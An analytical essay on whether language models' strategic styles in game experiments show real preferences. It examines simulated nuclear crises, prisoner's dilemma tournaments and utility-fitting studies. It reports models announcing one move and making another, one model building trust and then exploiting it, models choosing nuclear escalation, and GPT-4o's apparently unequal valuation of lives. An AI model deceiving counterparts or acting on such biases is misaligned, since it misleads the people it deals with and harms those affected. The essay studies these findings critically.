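# Emergent strategic behaviour in language models, and whether it shows genuine preferences

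## How a model's behaviour arises, and what emergence and preference mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text a small piece at a time, predicting each piece from the text so far. Companies build assistants on these models, and researchers have had the models play games in which one player's best move depends on what another does, such as repeated contests over trust, bargaining and simulated wars. The models' play shows some odd regularities. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models acted as national leaders in a nuclear crisis, and each showed its own style. One never chose all-out nuclear war, and another became far more aggressive in scenarios with a final turn.

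Researchers disagree about whether behaviour like that shows that a model has preferences. Part of the disagreement is about evidence, and part arises because different papers use "emergent" and "preference" to mean different things. Using either word well requires some idea of where a model's output comes from.

### Where an output comes from

In pretraining, the first stage, developers take a very large body of text and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that this task is demanding. For example, continuing a worked multiplication requires the method of multiplication, and continuing a story about two colleagues who secretly want the same job requires some representation of what each of them wants and knows. This stage produces a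 base model, which can continue almost any kind of document, presumably including a good deal of military history and game theory.

Post-training then shapes the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes as a loop. People rank a model's outputs, and a separate reward model learns from those rankings. The main model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the main model according to the score. For mathematics, code and similar work, developers often base the reward on an automatic check of the answer instead of human judgment.

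Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally, which matters for any claim about where a behaviour began. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a model that had skipped supervised fine-tuning and wrote malformed search queries. Every attempt failed the format check in the same way, so the reward stayed flat and there was no better attempt to reinforce. So if reinforcement learning gives a model a tendency to bluff, for example, the model must already have bluffed now and then.

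Most developers publish little about these stages. An exception is the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data and intermediate model versions from every stage of its Olmo 3 family (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Pretraining used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage added 100 billion tokens chosen to improve code, mathematics and question answering, and a further 50 or 100 billion trained the model to handle long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training at about 45 billion tokens, less than one percent of the total. Token counts are a poor guide to effect, though, and post-training still took about 9 of the 56 days needed for the larger Olmo model, partly because the team ran each step several times. The stages also overlap, because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put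 instructions and step-by-step reasoning into the midtraining data. The Olmo base model has therefore already been trained on assistant-like text before post-training begins.

The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers, including the role description, the scenario, the rules and the record of earlier turns. It changes which continuations are probable without changing the model's parameters. A prompt alone can be enough to produce an assistant, without any post-training. Marks and colleagues describe an early method in which researchers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before a user's question, and the base model continued in the same helpful manner. A prompt that casts the model as the leader of a declining power works the same way.

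The last factor is chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely token. If a model at temperature 1 gives "hold" a probability of 70 percent and "attack" 30 percent, it will attack in about three runs out of ten, even with the same parameters and prompt each time.

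A single run is therefore weak evidence of a tendency. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models at temperature 1.0, and in one experiment they offered each choice between a shorter and a longer task 30 times. Even over 30 trials, a model with no leaning would typically miss an even split by about nine percentage points by chance. They also shuffled the order of the options, which was sensible because several models strongly favoured one position regardless of which option was there.

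### Four senses of "emergent"

In research on language models the word usually concerns size. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard definition: an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) asks for more than that, and separates emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence, which would require a model to use compact internal summaries to solve a broad range of problems. Neither usage is what people have in mind when they call a strategic style emergent. They mean that the behaviour did not come from some source where one would have looked for it, and there are four such sources:

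1. The prompt does not ask for the behaviour.
2. The training objective does not reward it.
3. The training data do not contain it.
4. The developer did not intend it.

These can differ, as an episode at OpenAI shows. Starting with the release of GPT-5.1, the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins.

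Nobody at OpenAI intended this habit, so it was emergent relative to the developer's intention. It was also emergent relative to the prompt. The Nerdy instructions asked for playful language, but mentions of goblins also increased during training in samples without those instructions, at nearly the same relative rate. The habit was not emergent relative to the reward or the training data. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers with creature words above answers without them in 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI audited, and the fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5, contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins.

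The habit was rewarded only under the Nerdy instructions, but it spread beyond them. Rewarding a behaviour in one setting can therefore cause it to appear in others where it was never rewarded.

Papers on language models pick different items from the list, often without mentioning the others. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) calls backtracking and self-correction emergent when they appear without special prompting, but acknowledges that both are implicitly present in the pretraining data. Wang and colleagues call a preference emergent when training objectives do not explain it, and elsewhere when no one seems to have trained it on purpose. The goblins would count as emergent only under the second definition. Payne describes some of the models' behaviour as spontaneous, but judges that one model's refusal to go to all-out war was learned, which implies that it came from training.

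Researchers disagree about whether training data could explain one reported case of emergence. Ashery and colleagues reported that groups of models, paired at random and rewarded for choosing the same word, settled on shared conventions without central coordination. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) replied in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that such results cannot be distinguished from what leaked training data would produce. The game is well known in social science, so a model may simply reproduce an outcome described in its training data.

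Anyone who has the prompt can check what it asks for, but outsiders rarely get the access needed to check the rewards and the training data. Wang and colleagues accept that, without base models to compare with their 20 finished ones, they can't test which preferences came from pretraining or which choices in post-training produced the rest.

### Preference and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which someone ranks one thing above another. For models, we can start with a less demanding definition, a ranking of outcomes that helps explain choices. Part of the dispute is whether a preference requires anything more, such as a mind that holds the ranking.

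Utility is a way of writing a ranking in numbers. If an agent prefers peace to stalemate and stalemate to war, then 3, 2 and 1 represent the ranking, and so do 100, 5 and 0, because the preferred outcome only needs the higher number. The numbers do not measure pleasure, although economists once used "utility" in that sense. For such numbers to exist, the ranking has to be complete (the agent can compare any two outcomes) and free of cycles. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no utility function, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible. Expressing how much more an agent wants one outcome than another requires further assumptions, and usually choices between gambles.

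We can find out what an agent prefers by asking it, which gives a stated preference, or by watching what it chooses when the choice has consequences, which gives a revealed preference. The idea of revealed preference goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices and leave mental states out of economics.

Stated and revealed preferences are easy to confuse in language models because everything a model does is text. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) use "stated" for the principles a model gives in answer to general questions and "revealed" for its decisions in concrete scenarios. Wang and colleagues object that a model deciding about an imaginary trolley faces no actual choice, however vivid the scenario. In their own experiments, a model that picks a task must then do it. They cut off one set of long tasks after 300 tokens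 to save money, but the model could not have known this when it chose.

The stricter usage is better, because the looser one barely distinguishes a revealed preference from a stated preference given in answer to a longer question. The simulated crisis is hard to classify under the stricter usage, because a move affects the model's next turn but nothing outside the game.

### Why a choice needs a belief

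Even a choice with real consequences may not reveal a preference, because it also depends on what the chooser believes. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado. An observer who concludes that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will make bad predictions about what Sam will eat next.

The point holds for models, and a little arithmetic shows how much turns on it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, study medical decisions, and a stripped-down version of their problem has two possible states of the world: the patient is ill or is healthy. A model must say which. It can make two mistakes, a false alarm with cost F and a missed illness with cost M. Let p be the probability, in the model's own estimate, that the patient is ill. Then

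- saying "ill" has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F;
- saying "healthy" has an expected cost of p × M.

A model that minimises expected loss outputs "ill" when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when M/F > (1 − p)/p.

Now suppose the model outputs "ill". If its estimate was 20 percent, M/F must be greater than 4, so the model treats a missed illness as more than four times as bad as a false alarm. If its estimate was 60 percent, M/F need only be greater than about 0.67, so the model might treat either mistake as worse. An observer who doesn't know the estimate therefore can't infer the model's preference between the two mistakes.

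To deal with this, Yamin and colleagues ask the model for the probability separately from the decision, then work out which costs best fit its choices. The probability a model reports may differ from whatever drives its decision, so they treat the report as a stand-in and check that the results stay much the same when they ask in other ways. Hausman's *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000) argues that the notion of revealed preference is unclear and that economists should abandon it. His main example is game theory, where a good choice depends on what one expects the other player to do. Similarly, a model that escalates in a crisis may give little weight to the harm, or it may expect its rival to back down.

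### Preference and strategy

A strategy is a way of pursuing what one wants, given one's beliefs and situation. Beck discusses an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which a woman drinks coffee because she prefers the taste, but drinks tea on the day of an important meeting because she wants steady nerves. Someone who logs only the drinks will record a change of preference. If we know about the meeting, we can say that she wanted good taste and steady nerves on both days, and that steady nerves mattered more to how the day of the meeting would go.

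Different preferences can also produce the same behaviour. Two players may both hold back for ten turns, one because it wants peace and the other because it wants its opponent to relax. Their moves are identical until one of them strikes. A strategic persona, the recognisable style that a model shows across many games, therefore describes the model's strategy, and inferring what the model wants, if it wants anything, takes further evidence.

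There are three competing explanations for the behaviour in the games. The first is that the model itself has preferences, meaning that its choices fit a stable ranking of outcomes well enough for that ranking to explain them. The second, which is close to the view of Marks and colleagues, is that any preferences belong to a character that the model learned to simulate from human writing and that post-training or the prompt has selected. The third is that the behaviour comes from the set-up, through the roles, wording, available moves and deadlines that the researchers wrote into the test.

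## The simulated nuclear crises that raised the question

Much of the argument over these explanations concerns the nuclear crisis games that Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published in February 2026. Payne used three models, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. According to Payne, two studies from 2024 had found language models prone to escalate in wargames, in one case more so than national security experts. His own games ran for many turns, and he recorded what a model announced separately from what it did.

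### How the games worked

Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One player led State Alpha, which had the stronger nuclear arsenal, and the other led State Beta, which had the larger army. Each game used one of seven crisis scenarios, such as a dispute that allies were watching closely, a race for rare minerals or a suspected plan for a first strike. Nine games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the models were told the final turn, which fell between turn 12 and turn 20 depending on the scenario.

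On each turn both players chose from the same list of 30 actions, and neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. Payne adapted the list from the "escalation ladder" of Herman Kahn, a Cold War nuclear strategist, and gave each action a value:

- eight ways of conceding, from complete surrender (−95) to a symbolic gesture (−5);
- a return to pre-crisis positions (0);
- eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional military actions (3 to 100);
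- nine nuclear threats and strikes short of all-out war (125 to 950);
- strategic nuclear war, an attack on the opponent's capital and population centres (1000).

The models saw each action's description but not its value, because Payne did not want them to optimise a number. The player with the higher-valued action gained territory in proportion to the gap, so a model that escalated while its opponent held back would gain territory. However, the two gravest threats counted for much less until one of the players had gone as far as a tactical nuclear strike. A lead of 5 points ended the game. If neither player had reached that lead by the final turn, the one holding more territory won.

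The ladder's values are a poor measure of violence. Threatening the opponent's cities scores 850, while carrying out several tactical nuclear strikes scores 725, so a model that moves up from 725 to 850 may well have gone from bombing to threatening. In one game Claude described the threat as "staying below actual nuclear use", which is a fair reading of its description.

Every turn had three phases. In the reflection phase, the model assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own abilities. In the forecast phase, it predicted the opponent's next move. In the decision phase, it chose a public signal (the move it announced) and a private action (the move it made), which could differ. The text from each phase went into the prompt for the next, and the model had to explain how its action fitted its forecast.

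Payne describes the signals in one place as communication within a turn. In his more detailed account of the procedure, each player sees the other's signal only on the following turn, alongside the action it accompanied. If the detailed account is right, a false signal came too late to mislead the opponent about that action and could only affect the sender's reputation. Each player tracked the other's reputation through a panel showing the opponent's last five turns and a longer-lasting record of major betrayals.

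The last rule concerns accidents. Whenever a model chose an action worth 125 or more, the software had a 5, 10 or 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that stood one to three rungs higher, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation. The affected player learned that the escalation was unintended, but the opponent saw only the escalated action. There were 46 accidents, spread across 18 of the 21 games. The models were invited in the prompt to consider telling their opponents about an accident, but none ever did.

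### Three styles of play

Payne calls Claude a calculating hawk, Gemini a madman and GPT-5.2 a Jekyll and Hyde. The figures behind these strategic personas come largely from comparing each model's signals with its actions, which he counts as matching if they are within 50 points of each other. By that standard, GPT-5.2's signals and actions matched on 75 percent of its turns, Claude's on 72 percent and Gemini's on 50 percent.

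Claude's average combines two different patterns. At low levels, below 200 points, it matched its signals 84 percent of the time. Between 200 and 500 points, it matched them only 27 percent of the time and did more than it had announced 70 percent of the time. Above 500, it matched them 40 percent of the time and exceeded them the other 60 percent. Payne reads this as a deliberate strategy in which Claude built trust while the stakes were low and exploited it once they were high.

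Some of this contrast comes from how Payne measured it. Conventional actions have values close together, so a model that announces border probing (50) and then strikes deep inside enemy territory (90) counts as having done what it announced. Most nuclear actions are more than 50 points apart, so a difference of one rung usually counts as a mismatch. Payne also seems to have sorted the turns by the action taken, and a group of the highest actions will naturally include many that went beyond their signals.

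Comparing the direction of the mismatches across all turns is safer. Claude exceeded its signal on 18 percent of turns and fell short of it on 11 percent. GPT-5.2 exceeded its signal on 10 percent and fell short on 15 percent, while Gemini exceeded its signal on 24 percent and fell short on 26 percent. Claude was therefore the only one of the three that tended to do more than it announced, but the switch between low and high stakes was probably less sharp than it appears from the percentages by level.

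Gemini was hard to predict. Payne writes that it exceeded its signals at all levels, but in the overall figures it fell short of them just as often. Its opponents rated its recent signals as not credible 21 percent of the time, compared with 8 or 9 percent for Claude and GPT-5.2. Gemini wrote about unpredictability as a strategy on 29 percent of its turns, Claude did so on 14 percent, and GPT-5.2 never did. The profile of State Beta's leader also used the word "unpredictable". Gemini was the only model to choose strategic nuclear war, which it did on the fourth turn of a game about a feared first strike.

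GPT-5.2 held back in games with no deadline, where its average action had a value of 78, against 187 for Claude and 183 for Gemini. When it played itself, the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. It issued 241 conditional threats over the whole tournament, compared with Claude's 34, but seldom backed them with matching action. It also predicted that others would behave as it did, and underestimated its opponents' actions by 43 points on average. Opponents came to predict that it would not respond in kind, so they escalated.

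These descriptions come from a tournament of only 21 games, which Payne acknowledges is too few for statistical confidence in all of the findings. Each model filled just 14 of the 42 seats, including two in a game against itself.

### Limits that no rule imposed

The models also never chose some actions that the rules permitted. The clearest example of such a self-imposed limit is Claude's. It never reached strategic nuclear war in any game, and it often stopped at the same rung, the threat against cities at 850. In one game, Claude said it chose that rung because it "demonstrates our resolve without actually using strategic weapons". On this account, the important line was between threatening to destroy cities and destroying them.

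The limit on Claude's choices is real, but Claude also needed a little luck in where accidents occurred to finish with no strategic wars. It reached 850 in most of its games, and from there an accident of two or three rungs leads to 1000.

When GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, it wrote that it was avoiding population centres and would keep the strikes "strictly limited to military targets". Payne tentatively attributes this restraint to RLHF. Gemini, by contrast, threatened a full nuclear launch against its opponent's population centres in a contest over resources.

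In roughly 650 choices, none of the three models picked any of the eight conceding actions, not even the symbolic gesture. The mildest action they chose was to return to pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times. Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming. The scoring at least makes it less puzzling, since a concession could gain territory only if the opponent conceded more.

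News coverage mostly passed over the limits and focused on nuclear use. Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Payne gives that figure for games in which at least one side reached 450 or higher, where 450 is the value of the first tactical strike. But the higher values include threats, at 850 and 950, and he mentions three occasions on which a player made such a threat before anyone had used a weapon. The headline of the university's own statement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026), applies the same percentage to signalling, which is much milder than use.

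Presenting the decision as a game also affects whether a model will make it at all. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a later study, tested nine models in a simpler nuclear game. Several refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game.

### What changed with a deadline

GPT-5.2 showed a large deadline shift, which is a change in a model's choices when the scenario sets a final turn. Its median peak (the middle value of its highest actions in each game) rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Claude's stayed at about 850. The models' average actions and their wins, excluding self-play, were as follows:

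| Model | Wins without deadline | Wins with deadline | Mean action without deadline | Mean action with deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

On average, GPT-5.2 was below the other two models without a deadline and rose only to their level with one. This change helps explain why Claude went from winning all six games without a deadline to winning two of six with one, since Claude's own play hardly changed in the table. Three of Claude's four losses with a deadline were to GPT-5.2, which it had beaten in all three of their games without one.

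In the race for minerals, whoever held more territory after turn 15, the final turn, would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn and wrote that there was "no future turn to recover". It described nuclear use as extremely dangerous, compared it with certain defeat, chose a single tactical strike and won.

Claude once did something similar against GPT-5.2, in a game that Payne classes as open-ended. On turn 40, the last the rules allowed, Claude judged its own position catastrophic. It signalled that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175), then threatened GPT-5.2's cities (850) and won. The models knew about the 40-turn limit, so these games were not quite open-ended, and GPT-5.2 may not have been the only model that treated a last turn differently.

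The win count alone is modest evidence that the deadline caused the change. GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games against other models, all of them among the eight games with a deadline. If the wins had fallen at random, that would happen about 3 percent of the time. The opponents also differed, since GPT-5.2 played Claude, the strongest player overall, in three of the four games without a deadline but only three of the eight with one. The change in GPT-5.2's own actions is more persuasive because it does not depend on how well the opponent played.

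A bigger difficulty is that no scenario was played both with and without a deadline. The games with a deadline were also the ones about first strikes and regime survival, so GPT-5.2 may have responded partly to the subject of the scenario. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the two effects, though he thinks the consistency across scenarios favours the deadline as the explanation.

The paper quotes GPT-5.2 on turn 40 of the minerals scenario, still writing about avoiding "a spiral into actual nuclear employment". The counted games of that scenario stopped at turn 15, so the quotation probably comes from an earlier run in which nobody enforced the deadline. Comparing the counted games with a full set of games like that one would show much more clearly what effect the deadline had.

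### What the accidents changed

In Payne's count of nuclear thresholds, GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war in two games and Gemini in one. In both cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action, which an accident then raised to strategic nuclear war (1000). It had chosen a final warning (950) in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes (725) in the other.

The second case comes from a game about regime survival, with a deadline at turn 20. Payne presents it as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint. On turn 17, GPT-5.2 signalled 175 and followed through, and on turn 18 it signalled 350 but chose only a conventional assault at 80. On turn 19 it signalled 725 and chose 725, but an accident raised the action to 1000 and ended the game one turn early. The entire gap between signal and action, which looks like a major deception in the record, came from the accident.

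Several footnotes in the paper nevertheless say that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic nuclear war, while the main text and other footnotes say that it did not. The version with the accidents is more credible because it gives the original choices and fits the quoted reasoning about limited strikes. Payne also gives this version in *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a shorter account for general readers, which says that strategic bombing occurred a couple of times by accident and only once by choice.

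The deadline shift survives the correction, although it becomes smaller. Payne's figures by scenario imply that GPT-5.2's peaks in its eight games with a deadline were 450, 725, 725, 850, 950, 950, 1000 and 1000, which gives the median of 900. Replacing the two accidental values with 725 and 950 brings the median down to about 790, still more than four times the figure without a deadline. (It would be higher if GPT-5.2 had chosen something above 725 earlier in the regime survival game.)

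The accidents matter more for the win count, because both came on the final turn of games that GPT-5.2 won and may have decided two of its six victories. If it had won four games instead of six, the chance that all of the wins would fall in games with a deadline would be about 14 percent.

Accidents may also have affected the signal figures. The record for turn 19 lists the action after the accident. If Payne calculated the match rates from the same record, the software caused some of the cases where a model seemed to exceed its signal. There were 46 accidents in about 650 choices, which could matter for Claude because it exceeded its signal on only about 34 turns.

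Other figures conflict in ways that no accident explains. Payne writes that Claude reached exactly 850 in 10 of its 14 games, but his threshold count shows it reaching 850 or higher in only 9 (64 percent). He reports 12 comeback victories (35 percent of games) in one passage and 8 of 21 in a table. Twelve is 35 percent of 34, so the first figure may be left over from a larger set of games. Opponents backed down after 18 percent of tactical nuclear strikes according to the main text, but 14 percent according to an appendix. None of these discrepancies overturns a main finding, but they are a reason not to rely on exact values.

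### The earlier prisoner's dilemma tournaments

If the styles belong to the models, they should appear in other games too. Payne sees a resemblance to his research from the year before, in which he and Alloui-Cros entered models in seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and collected 31,949 decisions (*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, 2025). In each round, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting scores more in any single round, whatever the other player does, so cooperation makes sense only when further rounds are likely.

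The matches ended at random, with a fixed probability *e* after each round. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the first betrayal and then defects for good. A match lasts 1/*e* rounds on average (ignoring a cap of 30 rounds, which few matches would reach), so

- always cooperating earns 3/*e* points;
- always defecting earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 4 + 1/*e*.

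Against this kind of opponent, cooperating scores higher than defecting when 3/*e* is greater than 4 + 1/*e*, which is true when *e* is below one half. The researchers used values of 10, 25 and 75 percent, so defecting scores higher only at 75 percent.

The models played against each other and against ten fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. After each of five phases, the number of each type of player rose or fell according to its score. All the models received the same prompt, which gave the payoffs, the chance of the match ending and the aim of maximising the total score.

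Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated on 85 percent of its moves when the chance of the match ending was 10 percent, on 77 percent when it was 25 percent, and on only 2 percent when it was 75 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated on 88, 87 and 96 percent of its moves at the same three settings. It kept cooperating in the short matches, even though the fixed payoffs favoured defection there, and died out after two phases, while Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16.

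Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku took part only in the last tournament, in which each round had a 10 percent chance of being the last, and it was the most forgiving of the three models. After cooperating with an opponent that defected, it cooperated again 63 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for GPT-4o mini and 9 percent for Gemini. Payne and Alloui-Cros call these patterns "strategic fingerprints" and argue that they are evidence against simple memorisation, since all the models had presumably been trained on the same literature about the game. But they ran each tournament only once, and they left Gemini at its default temperature while setting the others to 0.7.

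Payne finds the parallels with the crisis games striking. They are strong for OpenAI's models, which were cooperative in one setting and restrained in the other, at least without a deadline. They are reasonable for Google's, which were quick to punish in one and quick to escalate in the other. They are weak for Anthropic's, which forgave most betrayals in one but won in the other by escalating beyond what they had announced.

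In the prisoner's dilemma, Gemini changed its play drastically when the game was likely to end soon, and OpenAI's model did not. The reverse happened in the simulated crises, where GPT-5.2 changed its play under a deadline and Gemini did not. The models came from different generations, which may explain some of this reversal. The endings also differed, because a player facing a deadline knows which move is the last, while a player facing a 75 percent chance of stopping after every round does not.

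## The view that a consistent pattern of choice is a preference

On the simplest account, to prefer A to B is to be disposed to choose A when both are available. It does not matter what the chooser is made of or whether it feels anything. Wang and colleagues use "prefer" in this sense, which lets them study what language models prefer without first settling whether the models are conscious.

A disposition covers more than past choices. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, because it would break if somebody did. Likewise, a model that would pick a short list over a long one has that disposition even in conversations where nobody offers it the choice. The claim that a model has a disposition therefore extends to untested cases, and testing them could show that it is false.

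### The philosophical case

Most of the philosophical support comes from interpretationism, which holds that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that beliefs and desires explain well. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We could predict a chess computer's moves by calculating the currents in its circuits (the physical stance), by working from how its program operates (the design stance), or by assuming that it wants to win, knows the rules and will find a good move (the intentional stance). Only the last is much use to an opponent. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this third way really has beliefs and desires, because being predictable in this way is all that having them involves.

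*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post, applies the intentional stance to language models. The design stance is enough for a hammer or an ordinary program, but knowing that a model consists of neural network layers running on graphics cards hardly helps anyone trying to get a useful answer from it.

Donald Davidson reached a similar position from a puzzle about language. An interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language can't work out what the words mean without knowing what the speaker believes, or the reverse. The interpreter has to solve for both together, and can do so only by assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about the surroundings. In Davidson's view, whatever a fully informed interpreter could learn in this way is all there is to learn about what the speaker believes and means. (He also wanted a thinker's words to have a history of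 causal contact with the things they are about, which is debatable for a model trained on text.)

An interpretationist also works out Sam's beliefs and desires together in the wasabi example. Liking wasabi explains why Sam eats one spoonful, but mistaking it for avocado explains both the spoonful and what Sam does next.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied the approach to models in *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025). Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote their definition, on which a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently well". One objection is that this definition is too broad, since we could say that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*,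 answer that such a hypothesis explains people's behaviour well but apples' behaviour badly. They argue that it also helps explain at least one thing that models do. A model can make up a new name and use it to refer to something, and it is easier to explain this by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to the model than by going through the details of its implementation.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious. They look for both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They find the evidence on stable dispositions inconclusive, although behaviour in games is some of the more suggestive evidence.

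Smolin and Wilder tested how well a single number, a model's degree of belief, could summarise its answers to different questions about the same case. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked the model sixteen questions, three about how likely something was and thirteen asking for a decision. They inferred the number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

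For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The predictions also carried over between different descriptions of the same problem. Telling a model to act if the probability is above one third, telling it that a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, and offering it a bet at two to one should all lead to the same decisions. Weaker models changed their behaviour with the wording and often required a higher probability before they would bet, but the strongest models largely did neither.

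This is good evidence that the models have beliefs in the interpretationist sense. It is much weaker evidence that they have desires, because in twelve of the thirteen decisions the prompt supplied the threshold or the payoffs. In those decisions, the strongest models showed that they could act on somebody else's preferences.

### Turning choices into a ranking

To find out what a model itself prefers, researchers usually start with forced choices. They show the model two options, make it pick one, and repeat this with many pairs. If its choices never varied, they could rank the options directly. But a model may pick A over B eight times in ten, so researchers need a way to turn such frequencies into utilities.

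The psychologist L. L. Thurstone's method, from the 1920s, treats the utility of each option as a quantity that wobbles. Each time the option comes up, its utility is a fresh draw from a bell curve with average μ and spread σ, and the chooser takes whichever option has drawn the higher number. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ converts a distance along the standard bell curve into the share of the curve lying below it. Suppose x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0, and both have a spread of 1. The fraction comes to about 0.71, and the chooser picks x about 76 percent of the time. If the spreads are only 0.5, the same difference in averages gives 92 percent. Some researchers simplify the calculation by giving every option the same spread, as in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026).

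The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a single score, β, and uses a slightly different curve:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βx − βy))

Wang and colleagues multiply the scores by 400/ln 10, about 174, to put them on the Elo scale used in chess. On that scale, the model should choose the higher-scoring option with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)), where the gap is the difference between the two scores. This probability is about 97 percent for a gap of 600 points, 76 percent for a gap of 200, and 50 percent when the scores are equal.

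These gaps measure how reliably a chooser picks one option, which may differ from how much it cares. Someone who likes tea very slightly better than coffee can still choose tea every time. The formula would then push the gap towards infinity, which Wang and colleagues prevent by adding a penalty on large scores.

With language models, we can read the probabilities directly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) has the model answer with a single token, and reads its choice from the gap between the scores the model assigns to the possible answers before the software draws one. For two answers at temperature 1, this gap determines the probability of each answer exactly as βx − βy does in the Bradley-Terry formula.

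This does not make every model a utility maximiser, because the gaps for different pairs could be unrelated. A ranking exists only if the gaps are consistent with each other. If x beats y by 1 and y beats z by 2, x should beat z by about 3. Researchers can test this by fitting the formula to some pairs and using it to predict the others. Poor predictions are evidence against the model having preferences.

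### The first large test

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made this approach prominent. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order. By default, they chose about 9,000 informative pairs from the nearly 125,000 possible and fitted Thurstone utilities to the answers.

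The fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0 percent of GPT-4o's choices in pairs left out of the fitting. When Mazeika and colleagues fitted the same formula to a program that answered at random, it predicted 50.3 percent. They also looked for cycles among sets of three outcomes, and found them in less than 1 percent of sets for the largest models, compared with the quarter that coin tosses would produce. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did better on both measures. The answers are therefore more orderly than random choice, though later work, including *Incoherent Values?* (2026), questions how far the order extends.

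GPT-4o's ranking stayed much the same when Mazeika and colleagues reworded the question, translated it into six other languages, relabelled the options or placed the question among software logs. In a separate test, they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire at a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

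In the finding that drew most attention, Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They fitted a curve, a × ln(N) + b, to the utility of saving N people in each country, then found the numbers at which the two utilities were equal. If a is the same for both countries, a tenfold rate needs a difference in b of only 2.3 × a. The model's leaning towards one country may be real, but the rate exaggerates it. If the model's choices depend little on the number of people, a is small, and a slight leaning can produce a large rate. With a at 0.1 and the spread of each utility at 1, for instance, a model with a tenfold rate would choose the favoured country about 56 percent of the time when the numbers were equal.
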